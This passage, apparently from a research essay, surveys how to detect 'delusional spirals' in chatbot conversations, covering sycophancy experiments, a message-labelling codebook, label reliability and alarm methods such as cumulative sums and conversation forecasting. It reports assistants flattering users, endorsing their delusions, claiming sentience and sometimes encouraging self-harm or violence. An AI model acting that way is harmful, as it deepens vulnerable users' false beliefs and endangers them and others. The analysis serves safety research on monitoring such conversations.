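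The simulated user also has no other source of information, such as a friend, and she never gets bored or closes the window. Brooks left his spiral soon after putting a neutral question to a different chatbot, which the simulated user can't do. The model also counts each reply as new evidence, whereas a real assistant may repeat one argument in different words.

Chandra and colleagues call their simulated ideal user an upper limit on how well people could resist being misled. This is doubtful, because a person who gives little weight to anything a chatbot says would be harder to mislead than the simulated user, despite being worse at statistical reasoning.

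Experiments with harmless beliefs support part of the model. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". When a chatbot was instructed to give only examples that fitted both the rule and the person's guess, such as 8, 10, 12, only 8 percent found the rule, and average confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100. When the examples were chosen at random from those that fitted the rule, 30 percent found it and confidence fell by 57 points. Both groups saw only valid examples, so the difference came from how the chatbot selected them. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 that had no instructions about examples, 6 percent found the rule. However, the task took only about five minutes,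 and participants had no reason to care about the answer.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of economic decisions and asked which way they were leaning before some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat, which is the opposite of what the Bayesian model might lead one to expect. Most of this effect disappeared when the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chat.

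Their explanation is that most users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the rest. That undermines the assumption that users think the bot is impartial. The experiment is much weaker evidence about spirals, because it measured the average effects of short chats on topics such as investing and charitable giving. An average over 1,500 people could easily hide a handful who responded the opposite way.

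### What a monitor should measure

A monitor needs labels for both speakers, in order, with separate scores for each. The z in Mehta and colleagues' equation is one way to calculate these scores. Unlike a simple count of flags, it gives more weight to recent messages. But even the slowest paths have half-lives of about 2.5 messages, so a message has almost no effect on the scores a dozen messages later, and the scores return to zero in each new conversation. They can identify an intense stretch of conversation but not a three-week trajectory. To detect the longer pattern, a monitor also needs a measure that changes more slowly and carries over between conversations, such as the share of a user's messages each day that endorse the belief. It should also use dates, since the equation treats a reply after a night's sleep the same as one after ten seconds.

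The assistant's score matters even if the delusion started with the user, because the company can change the assistant. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after producing a harmful message. In live conversations, a monitor could count how many times the assistant endorses a belief after the first time, and check whether it stops when the user expresses doubt.

As the truthful sycophant shows, a monitor would have to check the assistant's statements for omissions as well as errors, for example whether the assistant has mentioned any evidence against the user's theory in the past fifty messages. Measuring flattery instead may work poorly. In the number experiment, a chatbot told to be enthusiastic but not told which examples to choose did no worse than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved further from their initial leanings when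 the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. The user's contact with other sources matters for the same reason. A message such as "my brother read it and thinks I'm wrong" shows that someone else is still involved, and what the user writes about the brother the next day may show whether that is changing.

None of these scores would measure certainty, which is what rises in the Bayesian model. Mehta and colleagues' labels record only whether a message endorses a delusion. A user who thinks on Monday that he has probably broken modern encryption, and is sure of it by Friday, could get the same label on both days.

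## Labelling single messages

The labels used in Mehta and colleagues' influence model come from a codebook, a set of written definitions for judging messages one at a time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) applied it to donated logs from 19 people. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Nine participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method for faster-than-light travel. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

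### The codebook

The codebook has 28 definitions, or codes, in five groups. Eighteen apply to the assistant's messages and ten to the user's.

| Group | Codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5 | The assistant praises the user or explains away counterevidence |
| Delusional content | 8 | Either side states an impossible belief or treats the assistant as conscious |
| Relationship | 5 | Either side expresses friendship or romantic interest |
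| Mental health | 2 | The user reports isolation or a diagnosis |
| Harm | 8 | The user expresses suicidal or violent thoughts; the assistant discourages or facilitates them |

For each code, a language model receives the definition, the target message and the three messages before it. It may use the earlier messages only to clarify what the target message means. It writes a short explanation, quotes the words that support its decision, and gives a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakable). The label is yes if the score reaches the code's cut-off, which is 7 for sixteen codes and 9 for the other twelve.

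These invented messages show how three of the codes work:

| Code and cut-off | Counts | Does not count | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| User demonstrates delusional thinking (7) | "The prime numbers told me which of my neighbours are replacements." | "In chapter two, the prime numbers tell Ada which neighbours are replacements." | The code excludes fiction |
| Assistant ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas in the chat (7) | "People will date history from what you worked out tonight." | "That shortcut should save you an hour a week." | The code excludes ordinary praise |
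| User expresses intent to harm others (9) | "When he gets home, I'm going to break his jaw." | "I wanted to break his jaw back in 2019." | The code excludes past intent |

If the labelling model gives the first message about the neighbours an 8, the label is yes, because the cut-off for delusional thinking is 7. An 8 for the threat would be labelled no, because the cut-off there is higher.

All eight harm codes have the higher cut-off. Moore and colleagues chose the cut-offs to maximize precision, which makes sense for research statistics. A lower cut-off would probably be better for detecting suicidal thoughts, since missing a real case is much worse than having someone read a harmless message.

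The codes also exclude text addressed to anyone outside the conversation. This keeps the labelling model from flagging a poem or a work email, but it would also have excluded a draft of Brooks's warning to the National Security Agency if he had pasted one into the chat.

### What the labels found

Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 percent of user messages, and assistants claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. These figures average the participants' individual rates, so the longest log, with 121,415 messages, counts no more than any other. Pooling all the messages can give a very different result. For example, assistants expressed romantic interest in about 9 percent of their messages when the rates were averaged by participant, but in roughly a fifth when the messages were pooled.

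More than 70 percent of assistant messages were sycophantic, but this sounds worse than it is because the sycophancy group includes any unrequested summary of what the user has just said. Such summaries appeared in 36.3 percent of assistant messages, and therapists use them deliberately. As with other donated logs, there is no normal rate for comparison.

All 19 participants expressed friendship toward the chatbot and treated it as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the assistant was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages. But the baseline pools all the logs, including those with little or no romance, so part of the effect comes from differences between participants.

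To find out which codes predict a longer remaining conversation, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × fraction completed

Here "code" is 1 if the message has the label and 0 if it doesn't, and e^β₁ is the expected remaining length of the conversation with the label divided by the expected remaining length without it. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after the user or the assistant expressed romantic interest, and more than 50 percent longer after the assistant claimed to be sentient. Claims of grand significance and of abilities the assistant lacked also predicted longer conversations.

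I doubt these codes could forecast how long someone will keep talking. Once the fraction completed is fixed, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. For example, at the halfway point, 500 messages remain in a 1,000-message conversation and 10 in a 20-message one. The regression therefore mostly shows that these codes are more common in long conversations. People who form romantic attachments to chatbots may have longer conversations anyway. Moore and colleagues leave open whether the topics promote heavy use or result from it.

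The labels also covered how assistants responded to dangerous statements. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Assistants discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. Assistants discouraged violence in just 16.7 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3 percent. Only two participants had five or more messages with violent thoughts, so the violence percentages may not reflect how assistants respond to other people.

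### How often the labels are wrong

To test the labels, three people judged each of 560 messages, 20 per code, without seeing the labelling model's answers. For each code, ten messages were ones the model had flagged and ten were random. The model's labels matched the human majority 77.9 percent of the time.

Some of that agreement is luck. The model said yes to 299 of the 560 messages (53.4 percent), and the human majority said yes to 191 (34.1 percent). If both had answered at random at these rates, they would have agreed on a yes 18.2 percent of the time (0.534 × 0.341) and on a no 30.7 percent of the time (0.466 × 0.659), or 48.9 percent in total. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

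κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

That gives (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57. The exact figure is 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the human raters. The two figures measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the labelling model is almost as good as a person. The 0.566 measures the model's agreement with a majority vote, which corrects one rater's slips, while the 0.613 measures agreement between individual people. The raters also all co-wrote the study and knew the codebook well, so outsiders might agree less.

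Most of the model's errors were false positives. The human majority rejected 116 of its 299 yes labels and found only 8 cases it had missed. However, half of the sample were messages the model had already flagged, which makes misses look rarer than they are. The 280 random messages better represent what a monitor would encounter. Among these, the human majority confirmed 19 of the model's 49 yes labels and found 6 cases it had missed, for a precision of 39 percent and a recall of 76 percent.

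Reliability also varied widely between codes, though 20 messages per code allow only rough estimates:

| Code | Flags people confirmed | Kappa, model and human majority | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant expresses romantic interest | 11 of 12 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Assistant claims or implies sentience | 13 of 14 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| User demonstrates delusional thinking | 8 of 12 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
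| Assistant ascribes grand significance | 4 of 13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Assistant facilitates violence | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

The last two codes seem to fail for different reasons. People barely agreed with one another about grand significance, so its definition is probably too vague. This is a problem because encouraging grandeur is one of the hallmarks of a spiral, as Jared Moore, the study's first author, told Stanford HAI. People agreed very well about facilitating violence, but the model was usually wrong.

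The finding that assistants encouraged violence in a third of cases depends partly on that code. Flags on replies right after a user's violent message may be more accurate than flags elsewhere in the logs, but I would want someone to read those replies before I relied on the figure.

Two researchers read every user message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85 percent) but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62 percent). They did not look for messages the model had missed.

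Because of the false positives, Moore and colleagues recommend using the labels only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later test of newer models, used them as a filter. Automatic labels helped find candidate excerpts from the logs for 16 of the assistant codes, and eight researchers then read the candidates to check that they showed the behaviour.

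### Messages that are hard to judge

Fiction is hard to label because a story's setup may be far outside the three messages of context. Suppose a user proposes writing a ghost story and, 60 messages later, types "She spoke to me through the wall again." The proposal is no longer in the labelling model's context, so the model may label the sentence as a literal claim. The opposite error is also possible. One of the 19 participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Someone who had seen only the beginning of that log could have mistaken the later messages for fiction.

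Under the codes, flirting in a role-play with the assistant counts as romantic interest, but sexual role-play counts as delusional thinking only if the user explicitly endorses a delusion, such as that the assistant is sentient. This distinction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing whether the user is still playing. *DelusionEval* includes the written reasoning of a Qwen model that was discussing AI sentience with a user. According to that reasoning, the model shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the narrative through the user's love. A user who believes the chatbot is alive doesn't regard the conversation as fiction.

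The codebook excludes common religions and astrology, "even if they may be false". Because this exclusion depends on how common a belief is, it protects most believers but gives less protection to members of a small or new faith. It also gives the labelling model no rule for a message such as "God has chosen me to stop the flood", which combines a common belief with an alarming one. One participant tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet.

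Metaphor causes errors partly because the assistants in these logs often wrote in a mystical style. For example, the labelling model flagged a message about resurrecting the dead as facilitating self-harm. It is also hard to state a rule that separates the codebook's own examples. A line about "holding the trigger with steady hands" counts as facilitating self-harm, but a line about being "sharpened into blade and memory" doesn't count as facilitating violence because it is metaphorical.

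Euphemism causes the opposite error. The code for suicidal thoughts requires an explicit statement of intent, so it would probably miss "I'll be with my sister on Sunday" from a user whose sister is dead. Lowering the cut-off might not help, because the message still wouldn't fit the definition. A monitor would need a separate code for indirect statements and enough of the conversation to show that the sister is dead.

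Messages about unusual research may be the hardest to label. The code for delusional thinking covers ideas that are impossible or "extremely implausible relative to SHARED REALITY", with no exception for new research. "I've found a way to break modern encryption" could come from Brooks or from a cryptographer who has done it. To tell them apart, the labelling model would have to check the mathematics or guess from the tone.

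It might be better to label how the user and the assistant respond to evidence. The codebook has one such code, for assistants that explain away counterevidence. Its example is an assistant insisting that a first run's failure to find a factor doesn't mean the idea is wrong. The human majority found no instance of this behaviour in the 20 test messages, and the raters agreed slightly less often than expected by chance, so the test shows almost nothing about how well the code works.

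### Endorsement and conviction

Clinicians want to know not only whether someone endorses a delusion, but also how convinced they are (conviction), how much of their time it takes up (preoccupation) and how much distress it causes. The share of messages about the delusion roughly measures preoccupation, but conviction and distress are harder to measure.

Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, ran into this problem with recordings by people who had at least moderate persecutory thoughts. Two licensed clinical psychologists agreed on whether a diary entry contained a delusion in 61.8 percent of cases before an adjudicator settled their disagreements, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. They agreed on the intensity of the emotion expressed in only 29 percent of cases, so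 the researchers left intensity out of their main analysis.

In one entry, the speaker felt that people were researching them online for things to use against them, but also said that it took a while to realize how irrational such thoughts were. The psychologists labelled this a persecutory delusion, and so did one language model. Another model labelled it as no delusion, on the grounds that someone who expresses doubt doesn't have a fixed conviction. When the researchers had the two models debate the entry, the first switched to the second model's label.

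The researchers treat this as an error, and by their guidelines it was. But if a delusion is a fixed belief, the second model's answer was defensible, because the entry has persecutory content without firm conviction. A single yes-or-no label can't record both. A monitor could instead use one label for the content and another for certainty, with doubt as a possible value. Brooks's repeated questions about whether he was deluded would then remain visible alongside his claims.

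The three models in the study labelled types of delusion more precisely when given more detailed instructions. With only the names of the types, their precision was 52 to 60 percent. Adding definitions, exclusion rules and examples raised it to between 67 and 75 percent. The same level of detail made the models worse at labelling emotions, which people often imply without naming. Chen and colleagues suggest that their guidelines for emotion were less developed, so better ones might help.

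Moore and colleagues do not suggest using their codes to tell delusional logs from harmless ones. Several of the codes describe behaviour also common in ordinary conversations, and the study has no medical records or official diagnoses to compare the labels with.

### Comparing logs with clinical records

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford are planning a study that will compare the chat logs of patients with mental illness to their psychiatric histories and treatment records. López González describes the study in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF psychiatrists, hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict an acute crisis.

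Dated records could also show whether symptoms began before or after a change in chatbot use. This would help determine whether chatbots bring on psychosis, worsen it, or are simply used more by people who are already ill. Sarma compares the last possibility to how one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic.

One case shows what the records could add. A woman treated at UCSF had come to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself. ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". She had encouraged it to use "magical realism energy", a phrase that might lead a labelling model to treat the exchange as fiction. She had also gone several days without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants. Both are risk factors for psychosis, and none of the 28 codes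 covers them.

UCSF (2026) announced the study in January and expected it to start later in the year. The researchers do not appear to have published results as of early December 2026. To be useful for a monitor, the study will need logs from patients' stable periods as well as the weeks before a crisis, since a marker that appears equally often in both can't help predict one.

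## Turning message labels into an alarm

Even a perfect labeller would leave a monitor with only a string of yeses and noes for each code. The monitor still has to decide whether the string as a whole calls for a response, and at which message. Five methods differ mainly in how much of the history they use:

| Method | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst message | A severity score for each message | Take the highest score so far | Alarm once it passes a cut-off | Comes late when escalation is gradual |
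| Moving window | Yes-or-no labels | Share of flags among recent messages | Alarm while the share is above a limit | Misses a steady rate just below the limit |
| Cumulative sum | Labels, plus the flag rates expected in ordinary use and in a spiral | Add points for a flag, subtract points for no flag | Alarm when the total reaches a threshold | Mistakes a harmless burst of flags for a change |
| Forecast | The text so far | Estimate the probability of a defined later event | Alarm when the probability passes a cut-off | Mistakes a tense moment that will pass for a lasting one |
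| Model as reader | The transcript or a summary of it | Answer a written question about the whole | A judgment with reasons | Overlooks or misreports an early detail |

### Worst messages and moving windows

An alarm that goes off when the worst message passes a cut-off suits explicit threats, where one message is enough. But it would have gone off only hours before Alex Taylor's death, and the chance of a false alarm grows with every message a user sends. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but delays real ones further.

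A moving window uses more of the history. Suppose that 1 percent of user messages are flagged in ordinary use and 15 percent in a spiral, each independently, and that the monitor raises an alarm when at least 3 of the last 20 user messages are flagged. Any given window then has about a 0.1 percent chance of triggering the alarm in ordinary use and about a 60 percent chance in a spiral.

The weakness is that flags stop counting once they leave the window. If every tenth message has a flag, each window of 20 contains two, and the alarm never goes off, even after a year. A longer window makes the alarm react too slowly. Thirty messages into a spiral, a window of 200 still contains 170 ordinary messages, so only about 3 percent of the 200 have flags.

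### Adding up the flags

In 1954 the British statistician Ewan Page published a method that keeps a running total instead of a window. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version for yes-or-no outcomes, which tests whether a hospital's failure rate has risen from some unknown patient onwards. With user messages in place of patients, the total after message n is

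S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + W(n))

W(n) is the evidence from message n. It is the logarithm of how much more likely the label is in a spiral than in ordinary use:

- A flag adds ln(0.15 / 0.01) = ln(15), or 2.71.
- An unflagged message adds ln(0.85 / 0.99), which is −0.15.

The 15 percent is close to the rate of delusional thinking that Moore and colleagues found in users' messages, but the 1 percent is an assumption.

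Here is a short invented sequence with the alarm set at 5:

| Message | Label | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | +2.71 | 2.71 |
| 2 to 5 | No flags | −0.61 | 2.10 |
| 6 | Flag | +2.71 | 4.81 |
| 7 to 13 | No flags | −1.07 | 3.74 |
| 14 | Flag | +2.71 | 6.45 (alarm) |

The user who gets a flag on every tenth message, and whom the window missed, would trigger this alarm at the third flag.

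Because the total never falls below zero, a long history of harmless messages doesn't delay the alarm. Without that floor, 1,000 ordinary messages would bring the total to about −124, and it would take about 450 messages of a spiral to bring it back to zero. It would have been almost impossible to catch someone like Brooks, who had years of earlier messages about recipes and work emails.

In a spiral, the total rises by an average of 0.15 × 2.71 − 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.28 per message. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily the labels distinguish a spiral from ordinary use. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average delay is roughly the alarm threshold, h, divided by the divergence. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a guarantee that false alarms are on average at least e^h messages apart.

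| Alarm at | Average delay after a spiral begins | Average distance between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 18 user messages | At least 148 user messages |
| 10 | About 36 user messages | At least 22,000 user messages |

Doubling the delay therefore improves the guarantee by a factor of nearly 150. No other rule could do much better with the same labels. Detectors of this kind have to establish that "a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations", a phrase Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) quote in *Beyond boundaries* from a book co-written by the statistician Gary Lorden. Lorden's theory sets a minimum delay, which *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains in terms of evidence. Each message supplies 0.28 units of evidence on average, and keeping false alarms 22,000 messages apart requires ln(22,000), or 10 units, before raising an alarm. That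 takes 36 messages, and a monitor would need more informative labels to shorten the delay.

The guarantee is conservative because it covers the case where the total only just reaches the threshold. Here the total rises in jumps of 2.71 and usually lands well past it. Working through the possible patterns of flags gives an average of roughly 2,600 messages between false alarms for a threshold of 5, compared with the guarantee's 148.

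The average wait for a false alarm can also make early ones seem less likely than they are. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the wait is roughly exponentially distributed when the threshold is high, so about 63 percent of first false alarms come before the average. If the average were 22,000 messages, a user who sent 2,200 would still have almost a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

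The bigger risk is that the 1 percent figure is too low. If more than about 5.3 percent of a user's harmless messages are flagged, the additions outweigh the subtractions and the total tends to climb even though nothing is changing. Given the labelling errors described above, some harmless users could easily exceed that rate.

### Flags that come in clusters

These figures all assume that each flag is independent of the one before, which is rarely true in conversation. Suppose a novelist sends an assistant 1,000 messages, and ten are flagged because a character in the book is delusional. That is exactly the monitor's expected rate of 1 percent. If the ten flags are 100 messages apart, the total never rises above 2.71.

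But a novelist is more likely to write the scene in one evening. Suppose the ten flagged messages alternate with ten unflagged ones about punctuation and pacing. The total passes 5 at the third message and 10 at the seventh, then peaks at about 25.7. If the novelist writes one such scene every 1,000 messages, false alarms come just as often, and the guarantee of 22,000 no longer holds. A threshold of 26 would prevent these false alarms, but a real spiral would then take about 94 messages to trigger the alarm. The moving window also gives a false alarm, since half of its 20 messages are flagged.

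*Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) measures the effect of such dependence on a related test. Ignoring it multiplies the variance of the test's cumulative sums by about

1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + … )

where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring observations, ρ₂ the correlation between observations two steps apart, and so on. If ρ₁ is 0.5 and each later correlation is half the one before, the variance triples. A higher threshold brings the false alarms back under control but makes the test worse at finding real changes.

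One alternative is to count days instead of messages. If a day with several flags adds 2.71 only once, an alarm set at 10 needs at least four such days, so the novelist's evening can't trigger it alone. The alarm could still have come before Brooks wrote to the security agencies on the ninth day. But a novelist who works on the same chapter all week could still cause a false alarm.

Another option is to adjust the expected rate for each person, much as the risk-adjusted hospital charts allow for patients who were already more likely to do badly. If 10 percent of a horror writer's messages normally get flagged, a flag would add only ln(0.15 / 0.10), or 0.41. The monitor would have to set that rate from an earlier period and keep it fixed, because otherwise a slow spiral would raise the user's baseline.

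Flags also cluster in real spirals. Mehta and colleagues found that a user who has just endorsed a delusion is more likely to do so again. The figures of 18 and 36 messages are therefore rough averages, and some spirals would set off the alarm in their first bad hour while others would do so much later.

### Forecasting where a conversation is heading

Unlike a cumulative sum, which responds only to flags that have already appeared, a forecast estimates whether an event will happen. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) tried to forecast which online discussions would derail into personal attacks. Their main dataset had 4,188 conversations between Wikipedia editors, half of which ended in an attack. Human annotators had confirmed that every comment before the attack was civil, so a model couldn't succeed just by detecting earlier rudeness.

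The researchers first trained a neural network to generate the next comment in a million other Wikipedia conversations. They then trained it on the labelled conversations to estimate, after each comment, the probability that an attack would follow. If the estimate passed a threshold at any point, they predicted that the conversation would derail.

This caught 77 percent of the conversations that derailed, but it also flagged 44 percent of those that stayed civil, partly because any single comment could trigger the forecast, as in the worst-message method. On average, the first correct warning came three comments before the attack, and in more than half of the correctly forecast conversations it came at least three hours before.

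The model relied mostly on the content of the comments rather than their order. When the researchers shuffled the comments in both training and testing, accuracy fell from 66.5 to 65 percent on Wikipedia and from 63.4 to 59.5 percent on a second dataset, from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView.

Newer models have improved on this, but not by much. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu et al., 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView. The best, Google's Gemma2 9B, was right 71 percent of the time and had a false positive rate of 34 percent. On the same data, the 2019 network was right 63 percent of the time and had a false positive rate of 56 percent. The largest of the 13 models has 14 billion parameters, which is small by late 2026 standards, so current frontier models might do better.

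Tran and colleagues also checked whether models withdraw a forecast when a conversation calms down. Their recovery score is the share of all conversations in which a model rightly withdrew a forecast, minus the share in which it wrongly did so. Gemma2 scored 1.8 points (8.4 − 6.6). The 2019 network scored highest, at 4.9, probably because it had raised more false alarms and so had more to withdraw.

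People raise fewer false alarms on this task. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers play it as a game, uncovering one comment at a time and deciding whether to raise an alarm. In their second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 16 percent of the civil conversations, compared with 36 percent for Gemma2 on the same sample. Overall accuracy was similar because the volunteers missed more attacks. The volunteers were better at avoiding alarms just before tempers cooled. They weren't simply waiting for more tension, since they tended to raise alarms at moments that the model rated as less tense than those at which it raised its own.

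Kim and colleagues built a system meant to do the same. When Gemma2's estimate passes the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next comments. If at least eight of them would bring the estimate back down, the system waits for the real next comment. False positives fell from 34.3 to 26.7 percent and accuracy stayed at 70.9 percent, but recall fell from 76.1 to 68.4 percent.

Much of that is the usual effect of a stricter threshold. When the researchers used the test answers to pick a threshold for the original system, its recall was 66.8 percent at the same false positive rate. The simulated comments therefore raised recall by only 1.6 points, although the comparison favoured the original system.

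The method would be harder to apply to a spiral, which usually has no single datable event like a personal attack. The monitor's designers would have to choose one, such as the first message in which the user reports acting on the belief, and they would need good labels for it. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, found that training a model to forecast earlier reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were clean, but severely when they were noisy. The discussions in the tests were also very short compared with Brooks's three weeks, and half of them derailed, far more than in real forums.

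### What a late alarm costs

The eRisk shared tasks score detectors on lateness as well as accuracy. Every year since 2017, the organisers have given research teams shared data on people at risk of conditions such as depression, self-harm or pathological gambling. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a depression task with 909 Reddit users, 102 of whom the organisers had classed as depressed. A server released each user's discussion threads one at a time, in order. After each thread, a system could wait or raise an alarm, which was final.

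The main measure of lateness is ERDE, short for early risk detection error. It gives each user a cost and takes the average. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, sets out the costs for the version with a deadline of 50 threads, ERDE50:

| What happened | Cost |
|---|---|
| Depressed user, no alarm | 1 |
| Depressed user, alarm after k threads | 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − 50)) |
| Other user, alarm | 0.1296 |
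| Other user, no alarm | 0 |

A missed case therefore carries the same penalty as about eight false alarms. The penalty for delay rises from almost 0 to almost 1 around the 50-thread mark: it is 0.007 for an alarm after 45 threads, 0.5 after 50 and 0.993 after 55. Alarms after 5 and after 40 threads both receive practically no penalty, so ERDE50 barely rewards a system for raising an alarm before 40 threads.

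The organisers themselves say that the penalty rises too suddenly and that the score is hard to interpret. The 2025 results support the second criticism. Systems that raised an alarm for every user scored 0.10, and one that found only about 1 percent of the depressed users scored 0.11. These opposite failures received nearly the same score, and neither is very far from the best score of 0.03.

Parapar and colleagues therefore also report a latency-weighted F1. They multiply F1, which combines precision and recall, by a speed factor based on the median number of threads, k, that the system read before its correct alarms:

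speed = 2 − 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078(k − 1)))

Speed falls gradually, from 1 after the first thread to 0.97 after 8 and 0.74 after 69. The table compares some systems from the last two years:

| System | Precision | F1 | ERDE50 | Median threads | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-SCIR, 2025 (best F1) | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.82 |
| DS-GT, 2025 (alarm for everyone) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
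| HUGETIME, 2026 (best F1) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.81 |
| UNED-GELP, 2026 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Chiu, 2026 (main entry) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 8 | 0.70 |

The two years used different users, so the small drop at the top may mean nothing.

Chiu concentrated on the decision to stop. A small neural network takes as input the current probability of depression, its latest change, its highest value so far, the amount of text and the number of threads. The system raises an alarm only after three positive outputs in a row, which is meant to filter out a single emotional post. The evidence for this rule is thin. Among 179 held-out test users, it produced 16 false alarms, compared with 17 when one positive output was enough and 18 when two were required. In the official test, a plain threshold of 0.5 matched the F1 of the best version of the trained network.

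Most of the remaining errors could not have been fixed by any stopping rule. The system gave nine users who were not classed as depressed probabilities above 0.97 almost from the start, because they wrote with empathy about other people's depression or their own past episodes. Three depressed users never got above 0.30 in hundreds of threads. Context seemed to help, as precision in the official test rose from 0.71 to 0.80 when the system also read what other people had written in each thread.

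A median of eight threads is early only relative to the start of a user's record. Each user has one label for a history that spans years, about four and a half on average for the depressed users, and nothing marks when the depression began. A system can therefore do well by recognising someone who was already depressed in the first thread. eRisk measures how much text a detector needs, whereas the CUSUM delay is counted from the moment of change, as detecting an escalating trajectory requires.

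Another eRisk task looks more like an assistant's conversation, because systems interview simulated patients and some of the scores account for the interview's length. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) reports an average of 11.5 messages per interview with 20 such patients. But a monitor that only reads can't ask about sleep or hopelessness as an interviewer can, so it has to wait until the user brings them up.

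The penalty for a late alarm should probably jump when the user does something hard to undo, such as writing to the National Security Agency, so a fixed deadline of 50 messages would make little sense for spirals.

### Letting a model read the history

A language model given the full transcript can use information that is missing from the labels. It can connect an odd line to a story the user proposed much earlier, which would prevent many false alarms about novelists. It may also detect that a user has stopped mentioning his brother.

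But a model that rereads the whole conversation after every message would process about 500,000 messages over a 1,000-message conversation. It could instead read only the conversations that a cumulative sum has flagged. Even with a low threshold such as 5, a false alarm then only leads to one extra reading, which the user never notices. Alternatively, the model could keep updating a short summary, but an early mistake could stay in it permanently.

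OpenAI uses "safety summaries" to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 14 May 2026). Suppose a user writes on Monday that a colleague "won't be laughing next week", then asks on Thursday, in a new conversation, which door the staff use after hours. The second message looks harmless unless ChatGPT has some record of the first.

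A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI says that it keeps them for a limited time and that ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much history to include and how long to treat the note as relevant. The alarm in this design is a change in ChatGPT's own replies, since OpenAI trained it to respond to such context by calming the situation, refusing harmful details or suggesting something safer.

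OpenAI tested the updates on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Where the risk built up | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI did not publish. If the gains are relative, an improvement of 50 percent could mean going from 20 to 30 percent safe responses or from 60 to 90. The company also says the cases were deliberately challenging, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT responds safely to real users at risk.

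In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could reflect small errors in most summaries, but it could also reflect serious errors in about one in six, if those scored 1 and the rest scored 5. A summary that mistook a character's wish to kill his brother for the user's own could affect the user's later conversations until it expired. The scores also don't measure how often the model failed to write a summary when it should have.

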